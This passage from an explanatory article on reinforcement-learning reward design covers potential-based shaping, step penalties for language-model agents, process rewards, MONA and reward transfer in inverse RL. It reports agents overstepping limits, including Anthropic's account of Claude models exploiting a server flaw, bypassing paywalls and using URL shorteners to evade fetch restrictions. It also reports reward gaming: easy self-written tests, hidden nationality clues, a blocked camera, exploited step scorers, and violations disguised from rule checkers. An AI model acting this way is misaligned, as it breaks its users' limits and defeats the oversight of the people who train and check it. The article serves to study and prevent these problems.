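Behboudian and colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the reward alone. In their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns Q from the true reward only. It learns Φ from the advice separately, as before, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

Because Φ is learned from the negated advice, −Φ is the value of following the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the agent relies on Q alone.

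In the corridor example, a bonus of 0.5 per step makes the advice worth 2.05. If the robot already has accurate values for both routes, it takes the corridor as long as 6.56 + 2.05ξ is more than 8.1, or until ξ falls to about 0.75. With C = 100, that takes 25 trips.

This agent found the optimal policy in the four-square grid despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice in the small grid, and the advantage was clearer in the 20 × 20 grid and on the cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues picked C to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one in the small grid. A designer who knew whether the advice was good would have little need for protection against bad advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticises fixed schedules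 because they can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

Designers can fade out almost any hint, including an ordinary bonus. Once the bonus is zero, the agent is maximizing the true reward again, although it may need to keep exploring to notice that another route is now better. Potentials need a little more care. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that multiplying the whole extra reward by a falling weight breaks the cancellation. If the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 while the robot is on the last corridor tile, the robot has borrowed against a potential of 5 and repays only 2.5. The designer should apply the weights to the potentials instead:

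F = γw'Φ(s') − wΦ(s)

where w is the weight when the agent leaves s and w' the weight when it arrives in s'. The same w' then applies when the agent leaves s'.

The agent can also learn how much to trust each hint. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) multiply the hint for each action in each state by its own weight, and adjust the weights to increase the true reward. In their tests, the agent learned to ignore harmful hints and sometimes turned them into useful ones. This is attractive when nobody knows how good the hints are, but there is no proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

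A 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues, which Bahrpeyma describes, comes with a proof that it doesn't change which behaviour is best, assuming the agent eventually settles on stable policies. The method compares the agent's estimates of the true reward and of the bonus. It reduces a bonus that would make a worse action look best, and raises a bonus that would put one of the best actions at a disadvantage. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires a lot of exploration, the method kept the benefit of a bonus for exploring, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than no bonus.

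### A safe hint cannot state a requirement

A term that provably leaves the best policy unchanged can't forbid anything that policy does. In the original door example, turning the handle and ramming the door were both worth 9. Suppose the designer replaces the penalty for ramming with a potential of 4 for the handle and 0 for the ram. The learned values become 5 and 9, but the robot adds the potential back, so the two actions tie at 9 again. If ramming were slightly quicker, it would be the only optimal choice, however large the potential.

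The designer therefore has to decide what each term is for. A penalty for ramming belongs in the true reward if people dislike ramming, and the advice to use the corridor belongs in a potential if it is only a guess about speed. The two can be combined, because adding a potential to any reward, including one with penalties, leaves the best policy unchanged.

Some reward terms combine a real preference with a hint. The owner may value a predictable route at 0.1 per corridor step, while the designer wants 0.5 to speed up learning. The 0.1 should go into the true reward, where it raises the corridor's return to 6.97, still less than the kitchen's 8.1. The remaining 0.4 should be a hint. If the whole 0.5 went into the true reward, the agent would take the corridor even though the owner's preference for it is too weak to justify that choice.

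### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't establish how soon the agent will find that policy. It also doesn't specify which potential to use, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, and a reasonable-looking one can give misleading hints. Suppose two neighbouring tiles have potentials of 50 and 52. With γ = 0.9, moving to the better tile earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 52 − 50 = −3.2, so the agent is penalised for making progress.

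Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, so every optimal move earned exactly 0 and every other move earned less. An agent that started with all its action values at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, even a poor action turns out better than expected, so the agent keeps repeating the first ones it tried.

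Their remedy is to add the same constant to the potential of every state except those where the task ends. In theory this does not change the best policy, but it can make up for unsuitable starting values, which are hard to control in a neural network. It can also make every ending look too attractive or unattractive at first, so it suits long tasks better than short ones.

Researchers disagree about these results less than the apparent conflicts between them suggest. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work showing that shaping doesn't directly speed up learning in an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random, and that learning speed depends instead on how optimistic the agent's starting values are compared with the potential. It also cites a proof that some forms of shaping do speed up learning in agents that learn a model of their environment.

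Changing the potential during training causes a further problem for agents that use neural networks. Many of them store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma points out that if the software updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old one for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Updating both avoids that error, but the agent then learns from rewards that keep changing, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it does so.

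Limited training matters most for the delivery robot. If the designer stops after 200 trips, the robot may still be using the corridor because the hint sent it there and it hasn't tried the kitchen often enough. It would then behave just like a robot with the harmful bonus, even though its reward is sound. The designer can check by training another robot with potentials that favour a different route. If the two robots take different routes, the hints are still affecting which route each robot learns, and the designer should keep the robot that scores higher on the true reward alone.

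## Penalties and rewards on individual steps in language-model agents

The delivery robot had a short list of actions, but the designer of a language-model agent first has to decide what counts as an action. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the most detailed description treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The designer can also group tokens into larger actions, such as a step in a mathematical argument, a command typed into a computer or a phone call to a bank.

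In the token-by-token description, the model adds each action to the text, so the action becomes part of the next state. Two different actions therefore never lead to the same state, and the argument about the handle and the ram doesn't apply. The text also shows whether the agent asked for permission ten steps ago, as long as the software doesn't delete old text to save space. A reward on states could in principle express any rule about what the agent writes, but designers give up this advantage when they reward only the final result.

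Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and its outcome reward is 1 if the program then passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. An agent that corrects one line gets 1, and so does an agent that wipes a database before making the same correction. If wiping the database raises the chance of passing from 60% to 80%, it raises the expected reward by 0.2, so training will make wiping more common.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real agents using means that they shouldn't have used. The company found four types of behaviour in its Claude models:

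- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the tool that fetches pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. These cases don't show that outcome rewards caused the behaviour, but they illustrate a limitation of such rewards. An agent that pays the fee and one that gets around it end up with the same data, so a reward for having the data is the same for both.

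### Checking a rule at every action

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an assistant that phones companies for its user. The assistant should call only during business hours, complete a bank's authentication steps, and not keep calling someone who doesn't answer. Breaking these rules often makes the assistant look more successful.

They build on a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

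Li and Shi add a program that checks each action against fixed rules. The check uses only the action and the state before it, so the reward has the form R(s,a). If an action violates a rule, its tokens receive a penalty of −λ. Meeting an obligation, such as making a required check first, gives a credit of +β.

Rewards and penalties on individual steps can teach a model even when all its attempts have the same outcome. Suppose four attempts fail and earn 0 for the outcome, but two of them each include one forbidden command, which carries a penalty of 1. The average reward is −0.5, so the two attempts without the command score 0.5 above average and the other two score 0.5 below, and the model learns to avoid the command before it can do the task.

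The algorithm normalizes the outcome rewards and the rule-based rewards separately, then combines them. This keeps either from dominating the other, but it also changes what λ means. If the algorithm divides each set of rewards by its own standard deviation, as GRPO often does, doubling every penalty and credit has no effect. The effective penalty for a violation then depends on how much the rewards vary within the group, so a designer can't set it in advance the way the robot's owner set a penalty of 4.

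On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on outcomes did the work but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real commands into an isolated copy of an operating system. Here the rules flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

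| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell from almost one per productive action to about one in twenty, so the agent didn't avoid them just by doing less. The evidence that the penalties didn't lower the success rate is much weaker. Both versions failed at roughly nine tasks in ten, and with five runs each and this much variation, the experiment couldn't reliably detect even a halving of the success rate. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a model that is good at the tasks.

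### Why a penalty alone stops the agent

An agent that receives only penalties can get the maximum reward of 0 by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, by training a 30-billion-parameter model three times with each of five rewards.

| Reward | Result in three runs |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Kept proving theorems in all three |
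| Credit for reducing what remains to be proved | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| The same credit, but only if the proof succeeds in the end | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Penalty for steps with errors | Success fell to about zero in all three |
| That penalty plus a credit for progress | Success collapsed in two and reached 100% in one |

Adding an outcome reward doesn't always stop a model from learning to give up early to avoid step penalties. Suppose each faulty step carries a penalty of 0.1, and four attempts at a hard theorem contain 6, 4, 5 and 1 faulty steps. All four fail, and the last has only one faulty step because the model gave up early. The average penalty is 0.4, so the last attempt's reward is 0.3 above average, and the algorithm makes giving up more likely. An outcome reward of 1 for a finished proof makes no difference in this group, because none of the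 attempts finished the proof.

Once the model sometimes succeeds, whether trying is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the reward and the penalties. If an attempt at a proof averages six faulty steps, trying is worth p − 0.6, where p is the chance of success, so it beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.6. Mistakes are almost unavoidable in finding a proof, but an agent can fix a bug without running destructive commands such as wiping a database. If only those commands are penalized, a careful attempt has no penalty and is worth p, which is always at least as good as doing nothing. Whether a penalty discourages trying therefore depends mainly on whether the agent can realistically do the task without incurring it.

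### Four rules for penalties

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments.

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can recognize, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
4. Make sure that the agent tries the compliant action during training, and that it can't fool whatever awards the penalties and credits.

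Credits for correct steps need some care because they can create the kind of loop that people created when they trained cartoon dogs. Li and Shi give a credit only when the agent has an obligation to meet, but an agent that can create its own obligations could still collect credits repeatedly. They observed a mild version of this when they left the extra rewards on after the model had learned a task, and its episodes became bloated with needless compliance. They therefore recommend fading the rewards out.

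In a bug-fixing experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received credits for running tests and making checkable edits. Its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but it still fixed essentially no bugs. The credits directly rewarded some of these actions, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the model had learned some discipline. The model also repeated failed commands less often, which is better evidence.

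Another experiment shows why the agent has to try the compliant action before rewards can reinforce it. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped this, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The model never read the access-control file on its own, even when its instructions included the rule, so it never received the credit for doing so, and every method based on rewards alone ended with zero success. After a single demonstration, the model reached a 100% success rate on new tasks of the same type.

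Li and Shi also tested having the model judge its own actions instead of using fixed rules. In one customer-service test, the judge caught every violation, and about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Training on its judgements still left 0.94 violations per episode and no successes, while training on fixed rules gave 0.38 violations and a success rate of 33%. The fixed rules weren't reliable either, since that 33% has a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

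Li and Shi wrote most of the rules by hand, which they count as a limitation. In one set of tasks, though, three general rules based on labels for each tool worked almost as well. They haven't yet tested the method on live phone calls.

### Whether bad moves are easier to verify than progress

Li and Shi explain their results by arguing that real environments can easily detect bad moves but can't verify that an agent is making progress. They conclude that designers should use automatic checks for penalties.

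Whether this is true depends on what "bad move" means. It could mean an action that lowers V, the chance of success. An action's progress is V after the action minus V before it, so a bad move in this sense has negative progress. Detecting negative progress is generally no easier than detecting positive progress. But "bad move" could also mean an action that breaks a rule about how the task is done. A program needs only a clock to check whether an agent called outside business hours, regardless of whether the call helped.

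The claim is therefore much more convincing for requirements than for hints. Even some requirements are hard to check, such as the rule against false statements. In an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi found that rules could identify forbidden changes to a booking, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wanted. Generic rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop making risky calls, and its reward collapsed. Rules based on the airline's own policy avoided the collapse but never did better than the outcome reward alone.

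Progress is also easy to verify in some tasks. In Lean, for example, the computer counts the goals left to prove. When Li and Shi rewarded each reduction in that number as well as the outcome, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when they rewarded only the outcome. Every run eventually reached 100% except one outcome-only run that broke down.

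The obvious measure of progress in software repair, the share of hidden tests that pass, did not help. Two thirds of the 48 bugs examined had only one failing test, so partial success was impossible. On the remaining bugs, all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero.

*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress by comparing attempts. If a failed attempt at a household task passes through the same situation as a successful one, the successful attempt shows how far that situation is from the goal. A situation's value is γ raised to the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.9, moving from three steps away to two earns 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, even if the agent later fails.

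On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 62.8% success with this method, compared with 50.0% using outcome rewards alone and 48.4% using the best learned step scorer tested. This is a good counterexample to the idea that progress is too hard to verify. But the method needs at least one successful attempt in the group, because otherwise there is no goal from which to measure distance. A penalty for forbidden commands still works when every attempt fails.

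### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Researchers debated rewarding individual steps in mathematics well before language-model agents made phone calls. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process feedback on school word problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed fewer labels. But feedback on steps mattered for the quality of the reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, their best approach reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. Valid steps are a requirement for a tutor that has to explain its working, while for someone who only needs the answer, a reward for valid steps is a hint about how to reach it.

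In 2023 Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When used to choose among many solutions to the same competition problem, it chose a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a scorer trained on final answers. This was encouraging, but a model trained to maximize a scorer's scores is more likely to exploit the scorer's errors than a procedure that only chooses among finished solutions.

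DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing its R1 reasoning model in 2025 and dropped them for three reasons. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer ends up exploiting the scorer's mistakes, so the scorer needs repeated retraining.

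Judging individual steps is still difficult. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the labellers of Lightman's data stopped at the first error, although current models often notice a mistake and correct it later. Invalid steps can also lead to a correct answer. Their scorer therefore estimates how likely each step is to break a sound argument and how likely it is to repair a broken one. If an argument is sound with probability 0.5, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking it if it is sound and a 60% chance of repairing it if it is broken, the probability that it is sound after that step is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. In reinforcement learning, this scorer improved results by an average of 2.1% over an established one.

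### Step scores that cannot outvote the answer

More recent methods keep the learned scorer but limit its influence. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses it only when every attempt at a problem fails, which happens often. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

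When every attempt in a group fails, the method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores in the solution. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first step gets 1.2, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1. The method then compares these credits across the group. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses only the answers and not the step scores.

They also tested versions that used the scorer on every problem, and versions that multiplied the step scores into a single score for the whole solution. The averages below come from their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks.

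| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% |
| Multiplied step scores only | 10.0% |
| Multiplied step scores, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step credit only | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, used only when every attempt fails | 27.8% |

Restricting when the algorithm uses the scorer's scores clearly matters more than how it combines them. The overall gain is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, but these figures average the relative gains on each benchmark. The average result rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50%, came from a 30-problem contest in which it solved three problems instead of two.

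They also found direct evidence that a model can learn to get high scores from the scorer used in training without solving the problems. On hard problems, solutions from a model trained on multiplied step scores got 0.51 from that scorer but only 0.03 from a different one. With the restricted method, the two scores were 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the difference between them came almost entirely from how the scorers rated wrong solutions.

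*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores on every problem but gives wrong solutions as a group no bonus from them. Its method, PROGRS, averages the scores of the wrong solutions to a problem and subtracts that average from each, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model can still learn that some wrong solutions are better than others.

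In one of the paper's examples, the model had to maximize an expression with four variables and assumed without justification that all four were equal. This gave 0.75, while the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was otherwise neat, so it scored 0.736. The wrong solutions to that problem averaged 0.643, so this one received a bonus of only 0.093.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The same model trained on outcome rewards alone reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with sixteen. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues skipped the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%, so using the raw step scores was slightly worse than using none. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did better than the outcome-only models on three of six benchmarks, including MATH-500, but an outcome-only model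 did better on the other three, by 66% to 57% on one of them. These comparisons leave out most of the computation needed to run the scorer.

Both methods use step scores as hints, and neither has a guarantee like the one for potentials. Agrawal and colleagues prove a narrower result, that shifting or rescaling all the credits for a problem together does not affect their method. A scorer that gives higher scores to one type of wrong solution can still mislead the model on problems the model never solves.

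### Rewarding each step by an overseer's approval

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). An overseer, either a person or another model, rates each action by its foreseeable effects. The agent learns to maximize the reward for its current action, which includes this rating. Training gives it no credit for anything that happens later, so its discount factor is in effect 0.

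This matters most for tricks that take several steps. The delivery robot covered the camera only because doing so let it earn 10 from the forbidden shortcut on the next step. With MONA, that 10 doesn't count towards the decision to cover the camera. The robot covers it only if the overseer approves of covering cameras, and the overseer doesn't have to work out what the robot would gain.

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings.

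- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan. The reward was biased, and with ordinary training the model learned to hide clues to the nationality in its summary.
- An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes.

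MONA prevented the trick in all three. Its agents gave up some measured reward, but that doesn't matter where the reward came from blocking a camera. The main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. If the delivery robot's overseer doesn't know about the kitchen door, it will disapprove of turning towards the kitchen, and the robot will take the corridor, just as it did with the corridor bonus. The overseer still has an easier job than the designer who wrote that bonus, because it only has to recognize a good step rather than think of one. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks that fool the overseer.

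### Charges for length and tool calls

Long answers and tool calls take time and cost money, so a designer can penalize them, much as a robot's designer penalizes energy use. Such a penalty can be more useful when individual steps are scored, because step scores sometimes encourage padding. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues stopped subtracting the average score from wrong solutions, the average length of solutions to one set of contest problems grew from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens, and accuracy fell.

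A penalty on each tool call can lead the agent to check its work too little. Suppose a correct result earns a reward of 1, each tool call carries a penalty of 0.02, and one more test run would raise the chance of a correct result from 80% to 81%. The test run would add 0.01 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.02, so the best policy skips it. That is the right decision if the reward and penalty reflect what the designer values, but a designer who chose 0.02 only to discourage rambling has also decided how much testing the agent will do.

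Li and Shi tried a small penalty for every step on file-handling tasks with four stages. It made training worse, and they found such a penalty useful only for much longer tasks. It applies to necessary steps as well as wasted ones, so it has the same weakness as the penalty for faulty steps in a proof.

### Means that the checker does not recognize

Every penalty in this section depends on a program, a model or a person recognizing the action. An agent that can write its own programs can often take the same action in a form that no rule describes, and penalties can make it more likely to do so. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. Two are careful but fail, and two succeed by breaking a rule, one openly and one in disguise. The penalty for a recognized violation is 2. The last two columns show how far each attempt's reward is from the group's average.

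| Attempt | Outcome | Penalty | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Open violation | 1 | −2 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Disguised violation | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

The penalty discourages the open violation, but it also makes training reinforce the disguised one twice as strongly. A larger penalty makes this worse, because it lowers the average further. Training can only reinforce a disguised violation if at least one attempt includes it, so weak models may not have this problem. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a violation.

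The 0.66 violations per episode recorded on TerminalBench include only those the rules recognize, so a disguised deletion would not be counted. A designer can look for disguised violations by comparing the files before and after each episode, or by having people read a sample of the commands. Comparing files can reveal damage to them, but not an act such as reading private data, which leaves the files unchanged.

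The shortened web addresses in Anthropic's report are a simple way to get past a rule that compares each requested address with a list of forbidden sites, because the rule would check only the shortening service's address. The designer can add that service to the list, but there are many others, and an agent could also reach a forbidden page through a translation service or an archive.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This response didn't depend on recognizing each workaround. It is equivalent to removing an action from the robot's list, and it also rules out every legitimate use of the live web. Saved copies of web pages are often enough for a test, but an assistant needs the live web to book a flight.

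## Changing the robot or the environment

When an agent trained on saved web pages moves to the live web, its actions stay the same, but some of them have different effects. The same happens to a delivery robot when somebody waxes the floor or replaces its motors. After such a change, some rewards on actions still encourage the right behavior, while others start to encourage the wrong behavior without any obvious sign.

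### A slippery floor

Suppose the robot is one step from the desk and has one attempt to reach it. "Forward" succeeds with probability 0.8 and "careful" with probability 0.6, and reaching the desk earns a reward of 1. Since R(s,a) can replace R(s,a,s') in a single known environment, the designer averages over the outcomes and sets the reward at 0.8 for "forward" and 0.6 for "careful".

Then the cleaners wax the floor. "Forward" now succeeds only 0.3 of the time, while "careful" still succeeds 0.6 of the time. With γ = 0.9, the two actions have these values:

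| Reward | Forward, dry | Careful, dry | Forward, waxed | Careful, waxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed R(s,a) of 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| R(s,a,s') of 1 for a step that reaches the desk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| R(s) of 1 for being at the desk | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Only the fixed reward on actions still favours "forward". (The state reward arrives one step later, so its values are smaller.)

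The problem gets worse if the robot can try again after a slip. On the waxed floor, always choosing "forward" earns 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 2.16 under the fixed reward, although reaching the desk is worth only 1. If the floor is so slick that "forward" never works, the robot earns 0.8 per step forever, for a discounted total of 8.

A designer who knows the new probabilities can recompute the averages. But a 0.8 in a reward function could be either an average or a preference, and whoever moves the robot to a new building may not know which.

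### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning can produce such numbers without any averaging. An observer who sees an expert choose "forward" on the dry floor can't tell whether the expert wants to reach the desk or just likes going forward.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states. From the start S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The true reward is 1 for returning from A to S and −1 for returning from B. An expert goes back and forth between S and A. A reward of 1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b and 0 for returning explains this behaviour equally well. If a and b swap effects, an agent with this second reward keeps choosing a and visits B every time. Each round trip then gives it a reward of 1 by its own measure but −1 by the true one.

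The second reward is the first one plus a potential, as in the section on hints, with Φ = 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B. When T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to, such a reward has the form

R(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s).

An extra reward based on potentials leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the designer recomputes it from the states the agent actually visits. If the designer writes it as a fixed number for each action, that number depends on T, the old environment's rule for what each action does, so it is only guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged under that rule.

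The paper's method, AIRL, is meant to separate the two parts. One network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce steps that the network classifies as the expert's. The network's score for a step has the form g + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h a potential. If g can depend only on the state, then under the right conditions the information about the old environment ends up in h. The designer then discards h and trains the agent in the new environment with g as the reward.

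Their proof that g equals the true reward plus a constant assumes that

- the true reward depends only on the state
- each action has a single, certain effect
- all states are linked, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them
- training reaches its exact optimum.

The third condition matters in practice. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right on every step. It alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white one can't affect its choices. Demonstrations therefore can't rule out this altered reward. If the next robot can wait, the altered reward may lead it to stay on a black square. The condition fails here because no square leads to both colours in one step. It would hold if the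 first robot could wait too.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists the same restrictions and explains that linked states aren't enough when actions have random effects. If every action leads to the same random mixture of states, all the states can be linked, but the expert's choices give no information about the reward.

In the first of two transfer experiments, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go left in training and right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the test version had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

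| What the agent used in the test | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Inferred reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| The policy from imitating the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. The reward that included actions did about as badly as copying the expert, which makes sense if it mostly rewarded the expert's own moves.

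Leaving actions out of the reward isn't enough if a method can't learn the original task well. An older method scored −41.8 and −43.4 on these two tests even with a state-only reward. Leaving out actions also lowers performance when the robot and environment stay the same. On the ordinary Half Cheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840 with actions in the reward and 892 without them.

### Watching the expert in more than one place

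Since these 2017 experiments, researchers have found that they can keep actions in the reward if they watch the expert in several environments. Suppose the expert goes forward on the dry floor and carefully on the waxed one. Wanting to reach the desk can explain both choices, while a fixed preference for "forward" can explain only the first.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, and study which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method estimates which environment would make the next demonstration reduce uncertainty about the reward the most, and the expert then demonstrates the task there.

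They tested this on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations drawn from a set of ten training environments, they measured how far each method fell short of the expert in the worst of 1,000 new environments. The table shows the shortfall multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the first column, the training environments differ by similar amounts, and in the second, some are much more alike than others.

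| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by the method | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| All ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from having several environments at all. Choosing among them matters more in the second. With only one environment, inferring a reward was slightly worse than copying the expert, so a reward isn't automatically more portable than a policy. (The top row is for a version that skips the warm-up phase on which the method's guarantees depend. With the warm-up, the figures are 2.93 and 13.63.)

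In a test with 100 mazes, the method often picked unsolvable ones. An expert who can't get to any goal wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same. But more demonstrations don't help with a part of the reward that no training environment reveals. The method also needs small problems with a fixed list of states, and a known degree of randomness in the expert's choices.

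*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses larger simulated robots. It trains one network to represent the environment's dynamics and another to represent the goal, so that an agent can combine a familiar goal with unfamiliar dynamics. The method did better than earlier ones on new combinations, though it still needed some guidance from the new setting.

### Rewards that agree in one environment and differ in another

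The full transition reward did well on the waxed floor because the designer knew to pay for reaching the desk. A learned R(s,a,s') has no such protection. Let x be the reward when "forward" reaches the desk and y the reward when the robot slips. On the dry floor the average is 0.8x + 0.2y, and all of these rewards give 0.8:

| Reward for arriving, x | Reward for slipping, y | Average, dry | Average, waxed |
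|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The last row rewards the robot only for slipping, but you couldn't tell this from its expected return on the dry floor. For any number L, setting x = 1.12 − 0.4L and y = 1.6L − 0.48 gives an expected return of 0.8 on the dry floor and L on the waxed one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever an action's next-state probabilities change, a reward that perfectly matches the true one in the old environment can have any average in the new one. This applies to any learning method whose data depend on the reward only through the action values Q, including methods that learn from an expert's choices. The result is a worst case, and a learner that prefers simple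 rewards might well find the reward in the first row.

Other kinds of data can distinguish the rows. If people compare single steps, such as arriving and slipping, their answers give direct evidence about x and y. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, and a particular pattern of human error, the only rewards left unknown are those for steps that can't happen in the old environment. A new building may make some of those steps possible.

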